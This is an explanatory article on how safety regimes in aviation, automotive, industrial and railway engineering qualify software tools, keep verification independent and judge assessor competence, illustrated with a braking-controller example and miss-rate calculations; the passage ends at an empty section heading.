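# Tool qualification, verifier independence and assessor competence: how safety regimes decide whether evidence can be trusted

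## What makes a piece of safety evidence trustworthy

Before a new aircraft, car or chemical plant is used, its makers usually have to show that it is acceptably safe. They rely on test results, analyses and reviews, which depend on the software used to produce them and the people who checked them. Safety regimes therefore set rules for the checking as well as for the product. Tool qualification means showing that a project can rely on a software tool for a particular job. Verifier independence means keeping whoever checks the work separate from whoever made it. Assessor competence means that the people who judge the evidence as a whole know enough to do so. The same demands now apply to the organisations that test AI models, and to the AI models that some of them use as graders.

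Suppose a safety requirement is that tests of a car's braking program run every branch at least once. A branch is one of the two paths the program can take at a decision point, such as a check for whether a wheel is slipping. The team measures this with a coverage tool, which inserts counters in the code and lists the ones that moved during the tests. Embedded Computing Design's *ISO 26262* (2015), an article by the tool vendor GrammaTech, describes a fictional coverage tool, Cov, that sometimes fails to insert counters in parts of the code and omits those parts from its report without warning. If the program has 1,000 branches, Cov skips 60 and the tests run the other 940, the report shows 100 percent coverage. The team doesn't know whether any test ran the 60 skipped branches, and an inexperienced user may not think to check.

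Real coverage tools have faults like this. Zhang, Jia and colleagues, in *DEBCOVDIFF*, ran Gcov and LLVM-cov, the two most widely used coverage tools for C and C++, on 47 software packages and compared the reports. They found 34 new bugs, of which two crashed the tool and 32 produced wrong coverage reports. One bug was easy to spot because LLVM-cov reported that a condition had been true 18.4 quintillion times on a line that the same report showed had never run. (The tool calculates some counts from others to save time, and here it got minus one, which it displayed as a huge positive number.) But in a cut-down version of that program, LLVM-cov also listed only four branch outcomes where Gcov listed six, and a reader with only the LLVM-cov report could not have told that any were missing.

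Such errors are rare. The two tools disagreed on 199 of 168,549 lines, and about three quarters of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues inspected came from differing conventions rather than bugs. Still, a claim of full coverage is of little use if the one branch the tool skipped contains the fault.

### The safety case and its two kinds of evidence

A coverage report is one item in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* adds that the case must be "compelling, comprehensible and valid" and apply to a given operating environment. According to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), the practice grew out of disasters, notably the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. *Assurance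 2.0* (2020) dates the key innovation to the 1970s, when developers had to supply not just test reports but an argument explaining how the design and the tests combine to make the system safe.

The argument starts with the general claim that the braking system is acceptably safe. The next level lists the hazards, such as brakes that fail to engage or that engage without a command, and claims that the design deals with each. These claims are divided into narrower ones until a test report or an analysis can support each directly.

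Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, propose using two linked arguments. The safety argument contains only claims about the system and its hazards. A separate confidence argument gives the reasons for believing the safety argument, including claims about test plans, development tools and record-keeping. In the braking example, the result that the brakes engaged within the required time is evidence about the product, while the claim that Cov counts every branch is evidence about how other evidence was produced. The paper recommends the split because putting everything in one argument makes the document so large that reviewers overlook its weak points.

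The weight that process arguments can carry is disputed. *5 Criteria for Credibility* (Jackson, 2013) calls them "arguments by delegation", because they ask the reader to trust that somebody followed a good procedure. Jackson gives them minimal credibility when they come from a producer, for example when a producer states that a component was tested with full branch coverage. *CERN LHC Machine Protection Assurance Case Argument* (Joyce, Millet and colleagues, 2023) takes a similar approach to the machinery that protects the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. It argues from a technical understanding of how the design controls risk, rather than from compliance with a standard.

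This is a good objection to process evidence that replaces product evidence. It is much weaker against process evidence that supports product evidence, because every test result depends on the process that produced it. If the team tested last month's version of the braking program by mistake, the results are accurate for that version but irrelevant to the current one.

A harder problem is deciding where to stop. The coverage figure supports confidence in the tests, evidence about Cov supports confidence in the coverage figure, and that evidence needs support in turn. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) warns that evidence about evidence "could get horribly recursive". Replacing tools with people does not solve this. *Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests* (2014) leans towards automatic code analysis over human review, but finds that both rest on a further uncertainty, either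 the tool's integrity or the reviewer's competence. Hawkins and colleagues suggest, as a working rule, that safety case writers continue until no reasonable observer would deny that the item of evidence counts in favour of the claim. This rule ends the regress but leaves a good deal to the observer's judgement.

### How a clean result can mislead

A clean test result can be misleading for many reasons. Hawkins and colleagues list test cases that fail to capture the requirements, gaps in coverage, a faulty oracle (whatever decides which answer is right), testers who depart from the procedure, tests of the wrong version, and results corrupted before analysis. These problems have four more general causes.

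The tool that produces the evidence may be faulty. The Hubble Space Telescope reached orbit in 1990 with a main mirror of the wrong shape. As Rodney recounts in *Hubble Space Telescope SRM&QA Observations and Lessons Learned*, investigators traced the error to the assembly of the reflective null corrector, one of the devices that measured the mirror during manufacture. The opticians had carefully polished the glass to match a bad measurement. A second, simpler device did show the error, but the team used it only to check the mirror's radius of curvature and did not recognise the problem.

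The verifier, meaning the person or tool that checks one item of work, may share the maker's misunderstanding. Suppose the requirement for the brakes gives a speed without a unit, and the programmer and the tester who writes the expected results both wrongly read it as miles per hour. Every test passes despite the mistake, without any tool failing or anyone checking carelessly.

An assessor, who judges whether the evidence as a whole supports the safety claim, may be biased. An assessor who hopes for the developer's next contract can interpret an ambiguous result in the developer's favor without lying. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for testing and certification, distinguishes independence from impartiality. Independence is freedom from another party's control or authority, and impartiality is objectivity about the outcome, so a person can have either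 without the other.

The assessor, and the people around the assessor, may also lack competence. On 2 September 2006 the Royal Air Force aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, attributes the fire to leaking fuel that ignited on an exposed hot pipe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser. *The Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that the safety case was "riddled with errors" and "missed the key dangers". A summary of the findings, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, records that the ministry's team put a relatively junior person in charge of the task without adequate supervision, did not read BAE's reports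 carefully, and did not properly appoint an independent safety adviser to audit the case. Naming an outside adviser did not make up for people who didn't read the work carefully or know enough to question it.

### The vocabulary of checking

Safety engineers have separate words for several activities that everyday speech runs together.

| Term | Meaning | In the braking example |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking that a product meets its stated requirements | Tests show that the brakes engage within the required time |
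| Validation | Checking that a product suits its intended use | Track trials show that this time is short enough on a wet road |
| Assessment | Judging whether the evidence as a whole supports the safety claim | An assessor reads the safety case, including the evidence about Cov |
| Certification | A third party's formal statement that a product, process or person meets set requirements | A certification body issues a certificate for the braking system |
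| Accreditation | Formal recognition that a testing, inspection or certification body is competent and impartial | An accreditation body examines the certification body |

ISO/IEC uses "verification", "validation" and "assessment" a little differently. Verification means confirming that a claim is true, validation means confirming that a claim is plausible for an intended use, and assessment refers to the audits that lead to accreditation. Its definition of a third party is stricter than the everyday one. A third party must be independent of the provider and have no interest in the object as a user, so a consultant who works for the maker and under the maker's control counts as a first party.

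How much checking a system needs depends on how bad its failure would be. An integrity level is a grade of required rigour. IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for general industry, has safety integrity levels SIL 1 to SIL 4. A chemical plant's emergency shutdown system needs at least SIL 3 if the chance that it fails when called on must stay below one in a thousand. The standard, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1997), also limits what can be claimed for a single safety system. The claimed failure probability can be no lower than one in 100,000 per demand, or one in a billion per hour if the system works continuously.

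ISO 26262 assigns hazards in cars a level from ASIL A to D, based on how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and whether the driver could still control it. Sudden loss of braking at speed would typically be rated D, the strictest level. Aircraft software levels range from A, the strictest, to E. Flight-control software that could bring down the aircraft is Level A, and its tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself, which is much stricter than requiring them to run every branch.

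Rushby, in *Scientific Certification*, is sceptical of the whole scheme. Its reasoning, as Rushby describes it, is that developers cannot demonstrate how well they have done, so "we'll show how hard we've tried", and they try harder for critical parts. Rushby sees little evidence about which of the prescribed methods work, or that using more of them is better. Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010), in *Software safety*, make a milder criticism. They see a large gap between showing that a team followed a process and showing that its software has the claimed integrity level, and say that an argument about the product itself has to fill it. The standards are still changing. The IEC (2025) circulated for a vote a draft third edition of its definitions, which adds terms for software tools, artificial intelligence and levels of independence. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early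 2027 as the expected date for the finished edition.

### What a pass is worth

In a second talk also titled *Scientific Certification*, Rushby distinguishes uncertainty about whether the system will fail from uncertainty about whether the assurance process has failed. Engineers routinely quantify the first but seldom the second. A small calculation shows why they should quantify the second too.

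Suppose the chance that a braking program contains a dangerous fault is 0.2 before anyone checks it. One checker examines it. A fault-free program always passes. The checker's miss rate, *m*, is the share of real faults that it passes as acceptable. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance of a fault after a pass:

P(fault | pass) = 0.2*m* / (0.2*m* + 0.8)

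Suppose there are a thousand such programs, of which 200 have the fault. With a miss rate of 0.1, the checker passes all 800 sound programs and 20 faulty ones, so 20 of the 820 passes are wrong, or about 2.4 percent. With a miss rate of 0.5, it passes 100 faulty programs, so 100 of the 900 passes are wrong, or about 11 percent. If it misses every fault, the chance that a passed program is faulty stays at 20 percent, and the team learns nothing from a pass.

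The certificate looks the same in all of these cases. Cov's silent omission is harmful because it hides a higher miss rate in the testing, though it changes nothing in the braking program. A team that believes its miss rate is 0.1 when it is really 0.5 will understate the remaining risk by a factor of 4.5. If the team thinks the two values are equally likely, it should use their average, 0.3, which gives about a 7 percent chance of a fault. To reduce that chance to one in a thousand with this one checker, the miss rate would have to be about 0.004.

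*Assurance 2.0* reaches a similar result with the Kemeny-Oppenheim measure, which scores how strongly a piece of evidence supports a claim. A pass from a checker with miss rate *m* scores (1 − *m*) / (1 + *m*), which is about 0.82 for the better checker, 0.33 for the worse and zero for the useless one. In the paper's example, a test result scores zero until there is further evidence about the requirements and the oracle. In most cases the paper prefers rough grades of low, medium and high to calculated numbers. That is sensible when nobody has measured the miss rate, which is usually the case.

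There are five views in safety practice on how to make evidence trustworthy. The most formal is that a project should qualify its tools before relying on them, though aviation and the car industry grade tools differently. Some engineers prefer to check a tool's output instead of qualifying the tool. Others want the checker to be someone other than the maker. A fourth view is that evidence is only as good as the people who produce and judge it, so regimes should require proof of their competence. The last is that none of this can replace measuring how often a checker is wrong.

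These views differ on whether separate checkers make mistakes independently or miss the same faults for the same reasons. They also differ on whether it matters who chooses and pays the assessor.

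## Aviation's view: qualify the tool as strictly as its job demands

Aviation regulators let a software tool take over a check that people used to do, provided the tool gives at least as much confidence as the people did. The proof they require depends on how the tool's mistakes could affect the aircraft's software. A program that writes flight-control code has to meet nearly the same standard as the code itself, while the standard for a program that only measures test coverage is much lower.

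The best argument for strictness is that a tool repeats its mistakes. A programmer who rounds a number wrongly creates one fault, which a colleague may spot in review. A code generator with a wrong rounding rule puts the same fault wherever that rule applies, in every program any customer generates. If the customers have stopped reading the generated code, nobody is in a position to notice. Testing the generator on sample inputs helps, but nobody can test every input, and a rule may be wrong only for unusual ones. So the generator's developers have to write down each rule, review it and test it, as they would for software that runs on an aircraft.

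*DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (Pothon, 2013) explains that the committee behind the current rules, strict as they are, wanted to encourage the use of tools because tools can be more reliable than people at some kinds of analysis.

### From DO-178B to DO-330

RTCA, the American body that writes aviation standards, published its first guidelines for airborne software, DO-178, in 1982. DO-178B introduced tool qualification ten years later, according to *Software Development Tools for Safety-Critical, Real-Time Systems Handbook* (Kornecki, 2007). DO-178B divided tools into development tools, which can insert a fault because their output becomes part of the airborne software, and verification tools, which cannot insert a fault but can fail to detect one.

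The makers of a development tool had to satisfy the same objectives as the makers of the airborne software, but for a verification tool it was enough to show that the tool met its stated requirements "under normal operational conditions". *Software Verification Tools Assessment Study* (Santhanam, Chilenski and colleagues, 2007) calls this rule "rather terse". The same rule covered both a tool that checked whether programmers had followed the house style and a tool whose proofs allowed a team to cancel weeks of testing, although a mistake by the second tool would matter much more.

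In December 2011 RTCA replaced DO-178B with DO-178C and moved the detailed rules for tools into a separate document, DO-330. (EUROCAE, RTCA's European counterpart, publishes the same texts as ED-12C and ED-215.) The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Airborne Software Assurance* (2013) attributes the change to gaps and ambiguities in DO-178B, which the agency had been settling one project at a time. Pothon gives the example of a tool's operational requirements, which DO-178B treated as equivalent to ordinary software requirements in one passage and to the system requirements above them in another.

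### When a tool needs qualification, and how much

Kornecki reproduces three questions that the FAA used under DO-178B. Can the tool insert an error or fail to detect one? Will the tool's output not be verified as the standard prescribes? Does the tool eliminate, reduce or automate an activity that the standard requires? A project has to qualify the tool only if all three answers are yes, and DO-178C keeps this principle. A team that reviews and tests all its generated code can therefore use an unqualified generator. Compilers usually don't need qualification for the same reason, since the team tests the compiled program.

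DO-178C then sets the tool qualification level, or TQL, from the tool's job and the level of the airborne software. Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, gives the full scheme:

| What the tool does | Level A software | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1: its output is part of the airborne software, so it could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
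| Criterion 2: it could fail to detect an error, and the project uses its result to drop or reduce other checks too | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3: it could fail to detect an error, and its result replaces only the check it automates | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Criterion 2 is the new one. Suppose a tool proves that a program never divides by zero. Criterion 3 applies if the team uses the proof instead of reading the code to look for that fault. If the team also cancels the tests that would have provoked a division by zero, criterion 2 applies to the same tool.

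Pothon explains that DO-178C relies on several filters in a row, and this use of a tool removes one of them. If the code review and the tests each miss 10 percent of such faults, independently of each other, together they miss 1 percent. To keep that rate, a tool that replaces only the review can miss at most 10 percent of them, but a tool that replaces both can miss at most 1 percent, so it needs more evidence.

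Pothon notes that if a team cannot get the evidence for TQL-4, it can qualify the tool at TQL-5 and claim less for it, which in this example means keeping the tests.

### The steps, and the distance between TQL-1 and TQL-5

Qualification starts in the project's certification plan, where the team tells the regulator how it will meet DO-178C. The team names the tool, lists the checks it wants to drop and states the qualification level the table gives.

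The tool operational requirements come next. They describe what this project needs the tool to do, and need not cover functions the project won't use. FAS's *Clarification of Objective 4 from DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-0* (2020), a paper from the industry user group Forum for Aeronautical Software, states that these requirements must be complete, accurate, verifiable and consistent.

Levels 1 to 4 also require a tool qualification plan and evidence from the tool's developer about how it built the tool. The developer turns the operational requirements into tool requirements that cover every function, including those the project doesn't use, and then designs, codes and tests the tool against them. The user installs the tool on the project's own computers and tests it again there. This step includes validation, which DO-330 added and which requires the user to show that the tool meets the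 project's actual needs, including any that nobody wrote down. A tool accomplishment summary then reports the results to the regulator.

At TQL-1, the developer's share of the work is close to a full airborne software project. It includes detailed low-level requirements, a check of how much of the tool's code the tests ran, and tests that the tool stops instead of producing bad code when something goes wrong. The tests must also cover the tool's connections to outside components, such as file-handling routines.

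At TQL-5 the tool's developer need not supply anything. Pothon points out that nearly all the objectives fall on the user, who can meet them without seeing the developer's design, code or test records. A separate qualification plan is optional. According to FAS's *FTP1015 DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-10 TQL 5* (2020), the certification plan can instead include an overview of the tool and its interfaces, the qualification data the team will produce, any special considerations such as reuse, and who is responsible for what. At every level, the user must examine the tool's known problems and work out whether any affect the project, which Pothon concedes may be difficult without the developer's help.

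DO-330 also limits how far qualification extends to the other tools a developer uses to build and test the tool being qualified. As FAS explains, a helper tool that could insert an error must be qualified to the same level as the tool itself, while one that could only miss an error needs TQL-5. Helpers used on a TQL-5 tool need no qualification. The chain of qualification therefore ends quickly, though often at TQL-5, the level that requires the least evidence.

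A tool's qualification does not carry over automatically from one project to the next. DO-178B defined qualification "within the context of a specific airborne system", and DO-330 keeps the rule. One reason is legal, since regulators approve aircraft and equipment and look at software only as part of these. A better reason is that a coverage tool may work correctly on the parts of Ada that one project uses and fail on the C code of another. The next project can still reuse much of the evidence if the version, the requirements and the computers are the same and the level is no higher. If only the workstation changes, the user can usually handle this without the vendor.

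### A code generator: SCADE KCG

SCADE Suite, made by the engineering software company Ansys, lets engineers draw control software as a diagram of blocks and states. Its code generator, KCG, turns the diagram into source code. Ansys sells a certification kit with the evidence a project needs to qualify KCG at TQL-1.

A block in the diagram might keep a rudder command between −20 and +20 degrees. With an unqualified generator, someone has to compare the generated code with the diagram to confirm that the limits and signs were translated correctly, and do so again whenever the code changes. If KCG is qualified, the team can skip this comparison because the evidence covers the general rule for translating limiter blocks.

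DO-178C sets objectives for reviewing source code, such as checking that it implements the detailed requirements, follows the coding standard and is traceable to the design. Pothon reports that a project can claim credit for nearly all of them by using a qualified code generator. The team still has to work out the program's longest possible running time and maximum memory use, and confirm that the generator processed every input file.

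AdaCore's *TQL-1 Qualification of a Model-Based Code Generator* (2016), a slide deck about a different generator, adds that the project can save money by automating or removing some of the low-level testing and coverage analysis. DO-330 describes three ways to handle the low-level tests. A team can derive them from the diagram as usual, derive them from the requirements that the diagram implements, or test the generator once on a representative set of diagrams and rely on those results for every later release. The third option depends on the set being representative, and the team has to defend that claim to the regulator.

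KCG's qualification has limits. If the engineer typed 30 degrees into the diagram instead of 20, the code will contain 30, and the qualification evidence will still be sound. Pothon insists that a code generator should not be used to verify a model. Programmers also may not edit the generated code (Ansys, *Efficient Verification of Safe Space Software with ECSS-E-ST-40C and ECSS-Q-ST-80C*), because the evidence covers only KCG's own output. The compiler that turns this code into machine instructions still needs checking, and Ansys' *Efficient Development of Safe Avionics Software with DO-178C Objectives Using SCADE Suite* (2023) describes a separate kit for that.

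In the same handbook, the vendor claims that the generated code is guaranteed to have "exactly the same behavior as the software model". That is too strong. TQL-1 gives good grounds for expecting the translation to be right, but it rests on reviews and tests, which can miss errors in a code generator as they can in an autopilot.

### A coverage tool

A structural coverage tool such as the fictional Cov normally falls under criterion 3, so it needs only TQL-5, even on Level A software. The user writes the operational requirements, runs the tool on small programs whose correct coverage is known, and compares the results.

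The hard part is knowing the correct answer. At Level B, the tests must make every decision in the program come out both true and false. Take this line of Ada:

`Armed := Fast and Low;`

A line of code can combine two conditions to set a variable without branching. If the tests only run that line with both conditions true, a tool that looks for decisions only at branches will report full coverage. A position paper from a group of certification authorities counts every true-or-false expression as a decision, so the line still needs a test in which the expression is false. Santhanam and colleagues quote a warning from RTCA's supporting material about this kind of case: if the people choosing the tool misunderstand the objective, they can't tell whether the tool implements it correctly. They will write the misunderstanding into the tool's requirements, and the tool will pass qualification against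 them.

Santhanam and colleagues, working for the FAA, NASA and Boeing, tried a more uniform way of testing these tools. They wrote 165 small Ada test cases and ran most of them on three coverage tools, two commercial products used in aviation and one of Boeing's own. All three sometimes reported coverage that the tests had not achieved, which is the dangerous kind of error. One did so in 13 of 158 tests, another in 15 of 146, and the third in at least 23 of 156. The tool with the most errors of this kind made none on the Level C tests but 19 on the Level A tests, where the coverage rule is most complicated.

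The researchers deliberately chose cases where they expected trouble, so these figures aren't miss rates for ordinary work. Five of the errors in the first two tools came from limitations that the vendors had documented, and a project could avoid those by banning the language features concerned. The study doesn't show that tools fail after a project has qualified them, because qualification covers particular functions in a particular setting. But the researchers found the number of errors "somewhat surprising" for a partial test suite, and I think readers should too, given how little evidence TQL-5 requires.

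Defenders of TQL-5 argue that a coverage tool cannot put a fault into the aircraft, so its error does harm only if the code that the tests missed also contains a fault that the reviews missed. They also argue that stricter qualification might lead teams to return to measuring coverage by hand, which is slow and no more accurate. Pothon says that the committee decided against stricter qualification for this reason, although it did add validation and the review of known problems. The first argument is sound for most tools in this group. It's weaker for coverage tools on Level A software, because coverage analysis is meant to find gaps in the tests, and few later checks look for the same gaps.

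DO-330 also lets a team use a tool's service history to move it from TQL-5 to TQL-4. Pothon describes how this could work: the team records that another verification activity never found an error while the tool was in use, and proposes to drop that activity. This evidence is weak because the record doesn't show whether the activity was redundant or just bad at finding errors.

### What strictness costs

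Estimates for TQL-1 qualification often run to hundreds of hours per thousand lines of the tool's code. At 200 hours per thousand lines, qualifying a 50,000-line code generator would take 10,000 hours, or about six years of one engineer's time. If qualification saves 1,000 hours of checking the generated code per release, it would take ten releases to recover that time, not counting the user's share of the qualification work.

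Kornecki, writing when DO-178B was in force, thought that qualifying development tools rarely made sense. Checking a tool's output took much less work and led to the same approval, so teams had no incentive to qualify the tool itself. Vendors were also reluctant to disclose how their products worked. Kornecki's team looked for qualified development tools and found only a handful, mostly simple ones that companies had built for themselves. Even that information was anecdotal, because no central register existed and each company kept its own data. The same secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to find out how often qualified tools turn out to be faulty.

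DO-330 partly answers this objection by dividing the work between the vendor and the user, so a vendor can prepare its evidence once and sell it to many customers, as Ansys does with KCG. Companies still qualify their own generators. Aviation Today's *Thales Develops, Verifies Autocode Generator Using AdaCore Tool* (2017) reports that the electronics company Thales qualified one at TQL-2 for a Level B avionics project, as the table prescribes. The savings can be large, since Ansys puts verification at up to 80 percent of the development budget for high-integrity software. The cost objection is therefore strong for a tool that one team will use once or twice, but much weaker for a generator with many customers and frequent releases.

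A deeper objection is that TQLs measure effort instead of results, which is also Rushby's complaint about integrity levels. Nobody has published fault rates comparing TQL-1 tools with TQL-5 tools. The reply is that TQL-1 at least requires developers to state every translation rule, so reviewers have something definite to check. This helps, though how much is unknown.

### The rules in force

The FAA's current guidance is *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), known as AC 20-115D. Its European counterpart is EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017). Aviation Today (2017) reported that the European text followed two years of work with the FAA and industry associations. The two documents are almost identical on tools. Both accept DO-178C and DO-330 as one way to comply with the regulations and allow a company to propose another.

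They also let a company with an established DO-178B process keep using it, including its rules for tools, for new software if the process has no known deficiencies, has already produced certified software at the same level or higher, and meets a few other conditions. The company may not claim that this software satisfies DO-178C. A company that wants to make that claim for older software can still use the DO-178B process for a verification tool that needs only TQL-5. If the tool needs TQL-4, because its results replace other checks on Level A or B software, the company must requalify it under DO-330.

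## The automotive and industrial view: judge the tool by how it is used

Under ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard, a project may use an unqualified tool if the project would very probably catch the tool's mistakes. That depends on the workflow, so the same code generator can need extensive qualification in one project and none in another.

The case for this view is that a tool error does harm only if it reaches the car. If an unqualified code generator introduces a fault in one release out of 100, and a test of its output catches 99 percent of such faults, a fault gets through in one release out of 10,000. A generator that introduces a fault in only one release out of 1,000 still lets through ten times as many if nobody checks its output. The test also catches mistakes that qualifying the generator would not prevent, such as an engineer choosing the wrong setting. And a project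 with dozens of tools doesn't have the resources to qualify them all to a high standard, so it makes sense to focus on the tools whose errors would go unnoticed.

### How ISO 26262 rates a tool

Clause 11 of part 8 of the standard sets out the procedure. The team first decides the tool impact (TI) for each use of the tool. *Determining Potential Errors in Tool Chains*, by Wildmoser, Philipps and Slotosch, reduces this to whether a failure of the tool could put a safety-related fault into the product and whether it could cause the team to miss one. If the answer to both is no, the rating is TI1. Otherwise it is TI2. Even a program that zips files gets TI2 if the team uses it to pack the finished software, because it might corrupt a file.

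The team then rates tool error detection, TD, which is how confident it is that something in the tool or the workflow would prevent or reveal the error. TD1 means high confidence and TD2 medium. TD3 covers everything else, which TÜV SÜD's *ISO 26262 Certificates for Tools*, a presentation by a German certification company, calls "detection by coincidence". The two ratings give the tool confidence level, TCL:

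| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. A higher TCL means the project depends more on the tool and needs more evidence for it, the reverse of aviation's TQLs. Even the specialist publication Embedded Computing Design gives the TD scale backwards in its article on the fictional coverage tool Cov, with TD1 as the lowest confidence. The error doesn't change Cov's rating, since the article gives it the middle value, TD2, because an inexperienced user might overlook the missing code. Cov is also TI2, which makes it TCL2.

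### Four ways to qualify a tool

For a tool at TCL2 or TCL3, the standard offers four qualification methods. It recommends all of them at every ASIL, but "highly recommends" different ones as the risk rises. TÜV SÜD reproduces the 2011 edition's recommendations:

| Method | Highly recommended at TCL2 for | Highly recommended at TCL3 for |
|---|---|---|
| Increased confidence from use | ASIL A, B, C | ASIL A, B |
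| Evaluation of the tool's development process | ASIL A, B, C | ASIL A, B |
| Validation of the tool | ASIL D | ASIL C, D |
| Development to a safety standard | ASIL D | ASIL C, D |

According to Siemens' *Clearing the Fog of ISO 26262 Tool Qualification*, the 2018 edition no longer highly recommends the last method for TCL2. ISO is working on another edition and closed comments on a working draft of part 8 in March 2026.

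Confidence from use is easier to claim than to support. TÜV SÜD lists the conditions: the earlier projects used the tool for the same purpose in a comparable setting, its specification hasn't changed, and somebody has kept a systematic record of its errors. Tools change often, so many track records fail these conditions. In *IEC 61508*, a talk for the certification company UL Solutions, EL-Sayed (2024) shows a sample entry that justifies a compiler for SIL 2 software. The entry describes the compiler as "highly regarded in the industry" and mentions successful use on many projects, but it gives no version number or list of known errors.

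EL-Sayed also gives a formula for how much failure-free running is needed to support a claim about software in operation. The same arithmetic works for a compiler. If a compiler goes wrong once in *n* runs on average, the chance of *t* runs without an error is about e^(−*t*/*n*). To be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below one in a million, a team needs this chance to fall to 0.05, which takes about 3 million error-free runs. Those runs must also resemble the new project's, and someone must have been able to notice every error.

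Evaluating the development process means auditing the vendor, and auditing it again for new versions. Development to a safety standard is also indirect evidence that a tool works. Siemens, which sells chip design tools, objects that people don't always follow the process an auditor approved, and validates its own tools instead. Validation means testing the tool against its specified requirements, including how it reacts to abnormal conditions. The tests have to match how the project uses the tool. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) qualified a verification tool with a test set and argued that a subset of possible cases was enough. That is reasonable if the subset includes the kinds of fault the project relies on the tool to find.

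### IEC 61508 and the railways

IEC 61508, the general industrial standard, sorts tools into three classes by the effects their errors can have. CENELEC's *EN 50716:2023*, the European standard for railway software, uses the same classes. A T1 tool, such as a text editor, produces nothing that can contribute to the executable code. A T2 tool, such as a coverage tool, supports testing or verification, so its errors can hide a defect but can't create one. A T3 tool, such as a compiler, produces output that contributes to the executable code directly or indirectly.

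*Tool Chain Analysis Reduces Tool Qualification Costs* (Slotosch, Wildmoser, Philipps et al.) objects that IEC 61508 classifies each tool in isolation, so a project can't avoid qualifying a T3 tool by adding checks elsewhere. The railway standard is more flexible. For a T3 tool used on SIL 1 to SIL 4 software, the supplier needs evidence either that the output is correct or that the project would detect failures in it. This evidence can be a history of successful use, a validation of the tool, or a comparison with the output of a different tool.

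A railway supplier can therefore use a compiler that it has no reason to trust. CENELEC requires that tests cover a sufficiently high share of the code, that analysis shows any code the tests can't reach is correct, and that the checks on the compiled code can detect the kinds of error a faulty compiler would cause. If the supplier compiles the program again, it has to repeat the tests, analysis and checks. For a T2 tool, the supplier must identify the possible failures and say how it will avoid or handle them. A T1 tool only has to suit the job.

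EN 50716 replaces EN 50128, which had long governed railway software. In Slovakia, for example, the national standards office's notice *Railway Applications* (ÚNMS SR, 2024) set 30 October 2026 as the date for withdrawing the older standard.

EL-Sayed thinks the T classes miss some risks. A requirements management tool is T1 because it generates no code, so IEC 61508 requires no analysis of its risks. But if the tool silently loses a requirement, the programmers may never implement it and the testers may never test for it. EL-Sayed also objects that the demands on T2 and T3 tools don't rise with the SIL.

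The coming third edition addresses much of this criticism with an approach borrowed from the car industry. In the draft that EL-Sayed described, the required grade, from 1 to 4, depends on the tool's impact, the seriousness of the safety function and the chance of detecting errors. For a tool that could insert an error into the most critical kind of function, the minimum is grade 1 if checks on the tool's input and output reveal the error, grade 3 if the error shows up only in data derived from that output, and grade 4 if there is no such check. The IEC (2026) closed voting on the software part of this edition on 13 November 2026.

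### One tool chain, worked through

Suppose engineers draw a braking controller as a model. A code generator translates the model into C, a compiler turns the C into machine code, and a test tool runs the machine code on a circuit board and reports the results and coverage. The software is rated ASIL D. At first the team tests the model thoroughly in simulation but runs only a few tests on the board.

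All three tools are TI2. If the generator mistranslates a rarely used block, the few tests on the board will reveal the error only by luck, so the generator is TD3 and TCL3. *Best Practice Guideline Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2016), from the German electrical industry association ZVEI, gives the same rating to a generator whose output nobody tests systematically.

The team then adds a back-to-back test, which MathWorks, the maker of a widely used modelling tool, includes in its workflow for generated code. The test tool gives the model and the machine code the same inputs and compares their outputs. If the model outputs a brake pressure of 60 bar and the machine code outputs 80, the translation introduced an error. If the tests reach all the generated code, the team can argue that it would very probably notice a generator error. That makes the generator TD1 and moves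 it from TCL3 to TCL1, although the generator itself has not changed.

An assessor might not accept this. In ZVEI's example, a generator earns TD1 when the team fully verifies the generated code with tests, reviews and static analysis (automatic inspection of the code without running it). ZVEI also accepts a dedicated checking program or a second generator. A team with only a back-to-back test has to show that the test is about as good as these methods, and might end up with TD2 and TCL2.

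Suppose the assessor agrees to TD1. The comparison uses the machine code, so it also catches compiler errors in the braking program. But Slotosch and colleagues, who analyse a similar chain, point out that the compiler also translates the test program. An error in that translation could make a faulty braking program pass. The worst failure determines a tool's rating, so the compiler stays at TCL3 until the team also deals with that failure.

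The test tool also matters more than before. If it reports full coverage when the tests skipped a block, the team has no grounds for the generator's new rating. Slotosch and colleagues suggest repeating the tests at least once before release with a different compiler and coverage tool. They warn that two compilers may contain the same bought-in parser, the part that reads the source code, and so make the same mistake. If the team can rule this out, the ratings change as follows:

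| Possible failure | At first | With the back-to-back test | With the repeat run as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator mistranslates the model | TCL3 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| Compiler mistranslates the braking program | TCL3 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| Compiler mistranslates the test program | TCL3 | TCL3 | TCL1 |
| Test tool overstates coverage | TCL3 | TCL3 | TCL1 |

### Analysing a whole tool chain

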